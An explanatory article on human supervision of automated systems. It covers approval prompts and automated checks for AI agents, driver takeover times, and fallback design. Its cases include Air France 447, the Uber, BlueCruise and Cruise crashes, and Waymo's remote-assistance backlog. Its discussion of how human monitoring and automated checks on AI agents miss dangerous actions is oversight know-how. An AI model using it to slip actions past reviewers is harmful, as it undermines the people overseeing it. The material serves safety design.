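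Experienced users of AI agents may supervise differently rather than less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that these users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. An interruption prevents damage only if the user notices the problem in time.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Problem it targets | Main cost |
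|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Displaced judgement | Each case takes longer |
| Inserted test cases | Rare targets | More false alarms |
| Rotation and breaks | Falling attention | Each newcomer has to catch up |
| Fewer and weightier approvals | Approval fatigue | Some harmful actions go ahead without a prompt |
| Automated checks across many cases | Declines too gradual for one person to see | Confirmed results may arrive late |

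Telling people about the problem is easier than any of these measures, but it isn't enough. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Explanations have also given only limited protection, as in the study of clinicians and heat maps.

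### Judging before seeing the advice

Evidence is mixed on whether making people think before they accept an AI's advice reduces over-reliance. It did in a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues. Schlicker and colleagues based an experiment partly on that study, but their participants still deferred to the AI after thinking first.

Deciding first does leave a record of what the person thought, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend keeping for later audits. A hospital could use the record to count how often the AI's advice changes a right answer to a wrong one. It could also stop reviewers from revising their answers alone, and send each disagreement to a second reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from the AI. At the error rates in the earlier example with two independent sources, 14% of cases would need a second reviewer. This procedure protects the first judgement from the advice,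 but the heart-sound experiment did not test it.

### Inserted test cases

At many airports, software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. Airports do this to make threats seem less rare and to measure which screeners find them. An organisation that reviews AI outputs can plant errors in them in the same way.

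There is little evidence that inserting extra targets improves detection on its own. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the rare-target effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

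Planted errors are more useful for measurement. If an AI errs once in 1,000 cases, a hospital would have to review about 100,000 cases to see how its staff handle 100 errors. If the hospital plants an error in every 50th case, it needs only 5,000. If the staff catch 60 of the 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The software must remove every planted error before it can affect a patient. The hospital also learns little from planted errors about how staff would handle an unforeseen one.

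### Rotation and breaks

Mackworth's results suggest changing the person on watch about every half hour. This is practical for baggage screening, where each bag is a separate case, but less so for a chemical plant. The operators Bainbridge described took 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, so an operator who rotated every 30 minutes would spend at least half of each turn catching up.

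Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks and rotation for people who supervise AI agents, but have not tested them. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that limiting the number of prompts may be more useful than limiting hours. A break may not restore even the 17%. There is also little reason to expect a rested reviewer to resist confident wrong advice, since the doctors in the heart-sound study made their errors within 40 recordings.

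### Fewer and weightier approvals

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a tiring reviewer to show that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, and four of them, evenly spread, are dangerous. If it asks about all 200, the user sees one dangerous action in the first 50 prompts, with a 17% chance of catching it, and three later, with a 5% chance of catching each. On average, the user stops 0.32 of the four. If the agent asks only about the 20 riskiest actions, and these include three of the dangerous ones, the user has a 17% chance of catching each and stops 0.51 on average. That is about 60% more, but about 3.5 dangerous actions still go ahead.

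Fewer prompts can also make protection worse, as Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

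Participants who set rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided each time. The rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. The results still suggest that rules protect people only if people use them to decide in advance instead of choosing to be asked.

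An automated check can make those decisions instead. In Anthropic's test, its own check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and makes both the agent and the check, which might share a blind spot. It did not publish how often the check blocked safe commands in this test. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

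The wording of the remaining prompts matters because a person can judge "Delete 340 photos permanently" but may not be able to judge the command that deletes them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action.

### Automated checks for drift

Drift is a change in a system's accuracy over time, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or its patients change. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect drift than a doctor who treats one patient at a time.

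Suppose an AI normally errs in 4% of cases and a fault raises this to 12%. A doctor who sees five of its outputs a week would meet an error about every five weeks before the fault and every 12 days after it, and could easily put the increase down to bad luck. The hospital confirms the diagnosis in 200 cases a week, so it normally expects eight errors. It sets its warning to trigger at 17 errors in a week, which would happen by chance less than once in five years. After the fault it can expect 24 errors a week, and has about a 95% chance of getting the warning in the first week.

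The count depends on knowing the right answers, which may take weeks to learn from a biopsy or a patient's recovery. In the meantime, software can track how many patients the AI flags, or how often doctors overrule it. If the AI usually flags 10% of patients and this week flags 20%, either the AI or the patients have changed, and someone should find out which. A steady override rate is less reassuring, because most of the doctors in the heart-sound experiment did not notice that the AI was failing.

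A hospital-wide count can also miss a fault that affects few patients. If ten of the 200 weekly cases come from one scanner and the AI gets half of those wrong, the hospital can expect about 13 errors in total, too few to trigger the warning. If the hospital counted errors separately for each scanner, it would notice five errors in ten cases immediately.

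## Handing control back, and what happens if nobody takes it

Once a person or the automation detects a failure, someone may have to take control while the process is still running. The handover has six steps. The automation detects that it is reaching its limits and warns the person. The person turns their attention to the task and rebuilds their situation awareness. Control then passes to them, and both sides confirm who has it. If control passes too early, the person has to diagnose the fault while running the process.

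### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, reconstructed the next four minutes from the flight recorders.

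| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Detect the limit | The computers found that the speed readings were inconsistent |
| Warn | The crew got an alarm and a list of messages, but none said that the airspeed was unreliable |
| Regain attention | One co-pilot responded at once: "I have the controls" |
| Rebuild situation awareness | The other read out the messages in a disorganised way, and neither identified the right procedure |
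| Transfer control | This had already happened when the autopilot disconnected |
| Confirm | Later, each co-pilot took control from the other without saying so |

The aircraft could still fly. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and about a minute after the disconnection all three displayed speeds agreed again. Holding the same pitch and engine power would probably have kept the aircraft safe until the displays recovered. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept raising it.

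The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the stall had become worse, because the computers were rejecting the speed readings as invalid. When the co-pilot did lower the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

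BEA listed the crew's inappropriate control inputs and failure to recognise the stall among the causes. The autopilot was right to disconnect because it had lost data it needed, but it handed over control without indicating what had failed or what the crew should do first. A message such as "Airspeed unreliable: hold pitch and power" would have provided both pieces of information.

### Cars that need watching and cars that don't

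Cars on sale today divide the six steps between driver and machine in two ways, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. The driver has to detect the automation's limits, because the car may give no warning. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may do something else, such as watch a film, and the car has to detect its own limits and request a takeover in time.

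A car that allows hands-free driving can still be Level 2 rather than Level 3. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, allows hands-free driving on mapped highways but requires the driver to watch the road. A driver could easily mistake hands-free driving for permission to stop paying attention.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants to measure the time from a takeover request, or from a visible hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Average times for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

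They also compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Visual task without holding a device | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
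| Request by sound instead of only on a display | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers who have more time tend to use it, and an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that they also take over better, so the first row doesn't mean that a longer time budget is harmful. The longest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

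At 120 km/h a car travels about 100 metres in 3 seconds and 333 metres in 10. Braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared takes another 93 metres. A driver who responds after 3 seconds therefore needs about 193 metres to stop, and one who responds after 10 seconds needs about 426.

A designer can't use the 2.72 seconds as a time budget. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could take much longer than the averages, and the collisions happen among those slow drivers. Suppose the median is 3 seconds and the times follow the lopsided curve used earlier for control-room crews, with the same spread of 0.5. Then 4.5% of drivers would miss a 7-second budget and 0.8% would miss a 10-second one. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that drivers in one study took 1.9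 to 25.7 seconds when nothing urgent was happening. Almost all of the 129 studies used simulators, and times in real cars can differ substantially, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025).

### Hands on the wheel

Takeover time is measured up to the driver's first action, whether or not the driver understands what is happening. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds and still steer into a car in the next lane. According to earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise, a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully, and 10 seconds is probably enough. Both figures are well above the average time drivers take to touch the controls.

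For the same reason, a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel shows only where the driver's hands are. In 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was investigating Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. Fortune (2022) reported that in the crashes with video, the driver should have been able to see the emergency vehicle an average of eight seconds before impact. That is almost three times the average takeover time, so a driver who was watching would usually have had time to brake. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Fortune that it is "really easy to have a hand on the wheel" without really driving.

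### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each change it discarded her previous movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. It sounded a warning only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving.

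Nobody can respond to a warning in 0.2 seconds, so the operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road. Investigators concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time, but the operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show. Brown (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, also blames the design, which relied on sustained attention but included no prompts or other safeguards to maintain it. Uber filmed its operators, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. The company had also recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

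### Monitoring drivers by camera

Many newer cars use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head, and warn a driver who looks away for too long. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which this monitoring failed. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es that were using BlueCruise at night and hit stationary cars without the driver or the car braking.

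The first was in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, at 74.7 mph (about 120 km/h). In the last five seconds, the driver looked back and forth between the road and the central screen, which was probably showing the navigation system.

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.0 second |
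| Road | 0.2 seconds |

Ford's system warned drivers after they looked away for five continuous seconds, and even a brief glance at the road restarted the count. It therefore treated this driver as attentive. It had warned him twice in the last 30 seconds, after longer glances away, and both times he had looked up and then back at the screen. The warnings briefly regained his attention, but he never rebuilt his situation awareness.

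In Philadelphia the following month, the driver was impaired by alcohol and driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. She was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators reproduced her position in a similar car, the camera system classified a person looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

Better rules would catch some of this behaviour. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, a car must also track repeated short glances away from the road. It must warn a driver who looks away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. If a driver kept looking away for 1.5 seconds and back for 0.4, Ford's timer would never issue a warning, but the Euro NCAP rule would require one after about 12 seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last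 30 seconds, so he would have exceeded the limit too. It is unknown whether a third warning would have worked any better than the first two.

The NTSB wants US regulators to require cameras with rules of this kind in all new cars with partial automation. It considers Ford's combination of a camera and a steering-wheel sensor better than the sensor alone. The camera measures where the driver is looking, which indicates attention better than hand position does. But a driver can look straight at a hazard while thinking about something else or while too drunk to respond. The two crashes don't reveal how many others the cameras prevent, because a driver who looks up in time leaves no crash to investigate. They do show that designers should test how drivers respond to a camera's warnings before relying on it as a safeguard.

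The Ford system also depended on its drivers more than they probably realized. Above 65 mph, the cruise control ignored vehicles it had never detected moving, because Ford was concerned about false alarms and sudden braking. The owner's manual didn't mention this. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect the automatic emergency braking to react in conditions like these. Even if a camera keeps drivers watching the road, they may not know that the car won't brake.

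### Warnings that come too late

Other US investigations concern cars that fail at the first two steps of a handover. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine incidents, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which requires constant supervision despite its name. Tesla relies on cameras alone, which glare or airborne dust can blind. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras' view had deteriorated or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

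Tesla developed an update to the software that detects poor visibility, and estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually precedes a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

That November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal US crashes in federal records. The records show that the companies reported Autopilot or FSD as engaged, but they don't show that either caused the crash, and heavy redactions make it hard for outsiders to learn more. The records are also incomplete. Ford learned of one of its two BlueCruise crashes from a message board post and of the other from investigators.

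### Choosing a fallback state

Some drivers will not respond to any warning, because they are asleep, ill or drunk. A designer therefore has to decide what the car does if nobody takes over.

| Fallback state | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced functions | The system has lost one sensor but can still drive safely, perhaps more slowly | A second failure, or a person who doesn't know what has been lost |
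| Slow down | The driver may still respond | Faster traffic from behind |
| Stop in lane | The car can brake but can't safely change lanes | Another vehicle hits it |
| Pull over | The sensors and steering work and there is a clear place to stop | The car has to keep driving, possibly with a fault |

Stopping in lane on a highway creates the same hazard that killed three people in the two Ford crashes. In traffic moving at 120 km/h, a car that slows to 60 is hit at half the relative speed of a stopped one, with about a quarter of the collision energy. Stopping on the hard shoulder is safer than either, but getting there requires working sensors, steering and brakes, and a correct picture of the traffic. The more serious the fault, the fewer of these the car still has. Designers therefore need to provide several fallback states and have the car select the safest one it can reach with its remaining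 equipment.

An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it has to continue with reduced functions. On Air France 447, the flight controls switched automatically to a mode that still let the pilots fly but no longer prevented them from stalling the aircraft. One co-pilot mentioned the change, but the crew flew as if they did not understand what it meant.

### What the United Nations rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international requirements for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h in a single lane, mainly for traffic jams. The current version allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h, according to *ALKS* by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Drivers may use such a system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

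When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". It must switch off any built-in screen the driver is using for something else, but it can't switch off a handheld phone, the kind of distraction that added 1.33 seconds in the meta-analysis. The car must keep driving safely while the demand lasts. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it turns on its hazard lights and slows, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It must wait at least 10 seconds before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure.

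A car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 while braking to a stop. It must therefore be able to drive itself for more than half a kilometre after requesting a takeover. If avoiding an imminent collision requires braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, the car has to brake or swerve by itself. The regulation thus relies on the driver only for problems that develop slowly.

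On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185. It requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, rather than prescribing one manoeuvre. Manufacturers also need audited safety management and must monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026). A safety case can cover many more situations than a fixed list of manoeuvres, but its value depends on whether regulators can find the gaps in a manufacturer's argument.

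### The Cruise crash

A fallback can itself cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then began its fallback, which was to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

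An inquiry commissioned by Cruise reported that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and did not detect that the pedestrian was underneath the car. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side collision, because it clears the lane. The car pulled over as programmed, but its response was based on a mistaken assessment of the situation, much like that of the co-pilot who raised the nose. A human driver who had just felt the car run over someone would probably have got out to look.

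Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. A car that stayed still after every contact would also cause harm, for instance by blocking an ambulance after a scraped bumper. A reasonable rule is for the car to stay still until it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or beside it, or until a person has checked. Failing to detect a pedestrian is not such evidence, especially if the pedestrian disappeared from the sensors' view at impact.

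### A simple backup for a complex controller

A fallback is easier to trust if it doesn't depend on the software that has just failed. In 2001, Lui Sha described a design pattern called Simplex. A complex controller runs the system in normal operation. A much simpler controller, which engineers verify thoroughly, does only the basics, such as braking to a stop. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety, and gives it control before this becomes impossible. Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

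For a car that falls back to braking, the monitor needs to know how much clear road the simple controller requires:

clear road needed = speed × switching delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a switching delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, needs 4 + 40 = 44 metres to stop. The monitor must switch to braking before the clear road ahead falls below 44 metres, whatever the complex controller is planning. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the brakes, which is practical even when the complex controller is a neural network that nobody can fully check. The supervisor also no longer has a deadline for taking over, and can do so once the car has stopped.

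The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. Like any independent check, the monitor needs its own source of data, such as radar in case glare blinds the complex controller's camera. Verification also can't make up for information the system lacks. Even if Cruise had proved that its car would pull over smoothly without hitting anything it had detected, the car would still have dragged the pedestrian.

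The designer also has to decide how much road grip the monitor should assume. On a wet road that allows braking of only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 71 metres to stop instead of 44. A monitor that always assumes a wet road will intervene 27 metres too early on a dry one, and may brake for hazards that the complex controller would have handled. Frequent unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions and lead owners to switch the safeguard off. A monitor that can measure the road's grip avoids some of that braking, but it is harder to verify.

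## Staffing remote supervision for surges in demand

When a driverless car stops because it cannot work out what to do, nobody on board can take over, so it has to contact someone elsewhere. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice but the car still does the driving, from teleoperation, in which the person takes a more direct part in driving. Robotaxi companies rely mostly on remote assistance, which lets a small team serve a large fleet as long as few cars need help at the same time.

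### How many machines one person can serve

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an estimate that Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003:

machines per person = (time a machine runs unaided ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can serve ten robots, because nine keep running while the person helps the tenth. The intervention time has to include the time the person needs to understand the situation. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, added five seconds for situation awareness to the about 33 seconds pilots took to deal with a collision warning or a lost GPS signal by hand.

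The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that the machines need help one after another and that the person is never idle. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites tests by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight per person. Average workload can also understate demand during surges. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person serving ten laboratory robots would be busy between 9% and 31% of the time, depending on the task, but cautions that these averages do not limit how many alerts could occur at once or how long the waits could be.

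Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless vehicles. Each asks for help once in five hours, and each answer takes a minute. By the estimate, one agent can serve 301 vehicles, so about 3.3 agents are busy on average. Four would be enough if the requests were evenly spaced. If they arrive at random, and the length of the answers varies widely around one minute (an exponential distribution), the company needs some slack:

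| Agents on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average delay before an agent starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Two thirds | 1 minute |
| 5 | One third | 12 seconds |
| 6 | 15% | 3 seconds |

Six agents are therefore enough on an ordinary day.

### When every vehicle needs help at once

The calculation assumes that each vehicle's requests are independent of the others'. A blackout breaks that assumption because it puts out every traffic light in the area at once. Suppose each of the 1,000 vehicles now requests help after every ten minutes of driving. Within the first ten minutes, all of them have sent a request, and the six agents have answered about 60.

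A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait once the queue has settled:

R = N/X − Z

R is the average time from a request to the end of the answer, N is the number of vehicles, X is the number of requests the agents answer per hour, and Z is how long a vehicle drives between getting an answer and asking again. The law holds because each vehicle makes one request per cycle of driving and waiting. Each cycle lasts Z + R, so the fleet makes N ÷ (Z + R) requests an hour.

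Six agents answer 360 requests an hour, and ten minutes is a sixth of an hour:

R = 1,000/360 − 1/6 = 2.6 hours

During the blackout, only about 60 of the 1,000 vehicles are driving at any moment. To keep up with the vehicles' questions, the company would need at least 91 agents instead of six, even though no vehicle has broken down and each question still takes only a minute to answer. If the power returns within an hour, most vehicles will have spent nearly the whole blackout waiting for their first answer.

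### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account of the blackout. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing, a precaution Waymo introduced in its early days. During the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but confirmation requests spiked. Agents fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service that evening, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves. It resumed service the next afternoon.

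Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during the blackout, according to company data reported in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026), which covered a city hearing in March. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) account of the hearing, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. There were about 1,000 in the city, so some probably stopped more than once. People had to retrieve more than 60 of them by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

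The surge also overwhelmed the phone line that emergency services use to get a car moved. Dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) notes that, from July 2026, a California law requires companies to connect first responders with a person within 30 seconds.

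Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Waymo says it paused service as the outage persisted and officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he had heard the cars were blocking emergency vehicles, so he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for them to come off the road.

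Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on the Tesla crashes, suspected that Waymo was bad at sorting and assigning requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately. Smith and other experts also wondered whether the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. Waymo later described a backlog, which suggests that many requests did get through.

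Waymo's explanation and Koopman's are compatible, since an overloaded support centre produces a backlog. They differ on how far the scale of the outage excuses the backlog. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that "California loses power all the time." Years earlier, *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw and Hampshire, 2019) had calculated how many agents a remote support centre for driverless vehicles needs when requests arrive in batches.

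The 7,000 crossings show the cars could often get past a dark signal. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how many of those crossings needed an agent, and the company declined to tell the hearing how long stopped cars had obstructed traffic. It said it had given its cars more information about regional outages so they would cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it had given hotline staff more training, set up a triage system and improved staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

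Robotaxis have obstructed emergency crews on other occasions. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares and flashing lights. It called this a "functional insufficiency", said emergency scenes are not rare edge cases, and summoned companies to meetings by the end of the month. More remote agents would solve only part of this problem, because a car that does not recognise an emergency scene will not request help with it.

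### What companies told the Senate inquiry

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote agents. Waymo replied that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. Roughly half were in the Philippines, and the rest, including everyone who handles collisions and emergencies, were in Arizona and Michigan.

That is about 43 vehicles per agent, well below the 301 in the invented example. Whether 70 agents are enough also depends on how often the cars request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers. This would reduce the agents' workload on an ordinary day, but the company did not say whether it was still true during the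 blackout.

The report also criticises the delay in sending data between cars and agents. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Other companies reported averages from about 80 to 300 milliseconds, and some gave no figures. Research cited in the report suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, which matters for Tesla, whose agents can drive a car at up to 10 mph. For a stationary car awaiting advice, an extra tenth of a second matters far less than minutes in a queue. Waymo said that its cars normally get an answer within seconds, but that is an average, like the workloads of the laboratory robots, and doesn't show how long cars wait during a surge.

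Markey's argument about the quality of the answers is stronger. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Texas casts doubt on that.

### The Austin school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but nobody was hurt.

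These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after similar incidents. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether a recall had worked.

The car was right to stop, but the remote agent's answer led it to do the wrong thing. This was a false override, and the NTSB has not reported that the agent was short of time. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images. The agent's location makes the first less likely, because Waymo's agents without US licences are overseas. A delay of 150 milliseconds is also a poor explanation for the agent missing signals that stayed on throughout.

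Waymo stresses that its agents advise and do not drive. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. For safety purposes Koopman is right, because if the car will move based on an answer, the designer has to treat a wrong answer as a driving error.

### Choosing among the remedies

Asking fewer questions attacks the surge at its source, and it was Waymo's main change to its cars. But even a large reduction may not be enough by itself. This table applies the queueing law to the invented blackout:

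| How often each vehicle asks | Average wait with 6 agents | Average wait with 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes of driving | 2.6 hours | 40 minutes |
| After an hour of driving | 1.8 hours | About 1 minute |

Together, the two changes reduce the wait to little more than the time an agent takes to answer, but neither is enough on its own to keep traffic moving. Having cars ask fewer questions is risky because some of the questions were useful. Before removing a confirmation check, a company should look at how often agents' answers changed what the car did, and how often the change was right.

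Reserve staff help with surges nobody predicted, but most are idle on ordinary days. Sharing agents among cities lowers the cost, because a blackout seldom affects every city at once. Even so, if 70 agents all turned to the 1,000 vehicles in the example, the average wait would be about four minutes, and 30% of the fleet would be stopped at any moment. Waymo also certifies agents for particular kinds of request, so not every agent on duty can handle every request.

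Priority queues don't shorten the average wait, but they determine which vehicles wait longest. If 50 of the stopped vehicles are blocking ambulances or other robotaxis, six agents can answer those 50 in just over eight minutes by taking them first. To do this, the company needs to know which vehicles are most urgent. Emergency services could tell it, but they need a phone line that someone answers. Remote advice also can't move a car with a flat battery, which needs a recovery crew. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several Waymos in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic on 4 July 2026.

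Second checks address wrong answers rather than delays. They help less if the same fault, such as a poor camera view, misleads both agents. For the question about the school bus, only a "No" needs checking, because a mistaken "Yes" would just make the car wait longer behind a bus. Limiting checks to answers that could kill someone if wrong also limits the extra work. If one question in 20 needs a second agent, the workload rises by 5%. In a surge, a car that cannot get the second answer should stay where it is, provided it isn't blocking an emergency vehicle.

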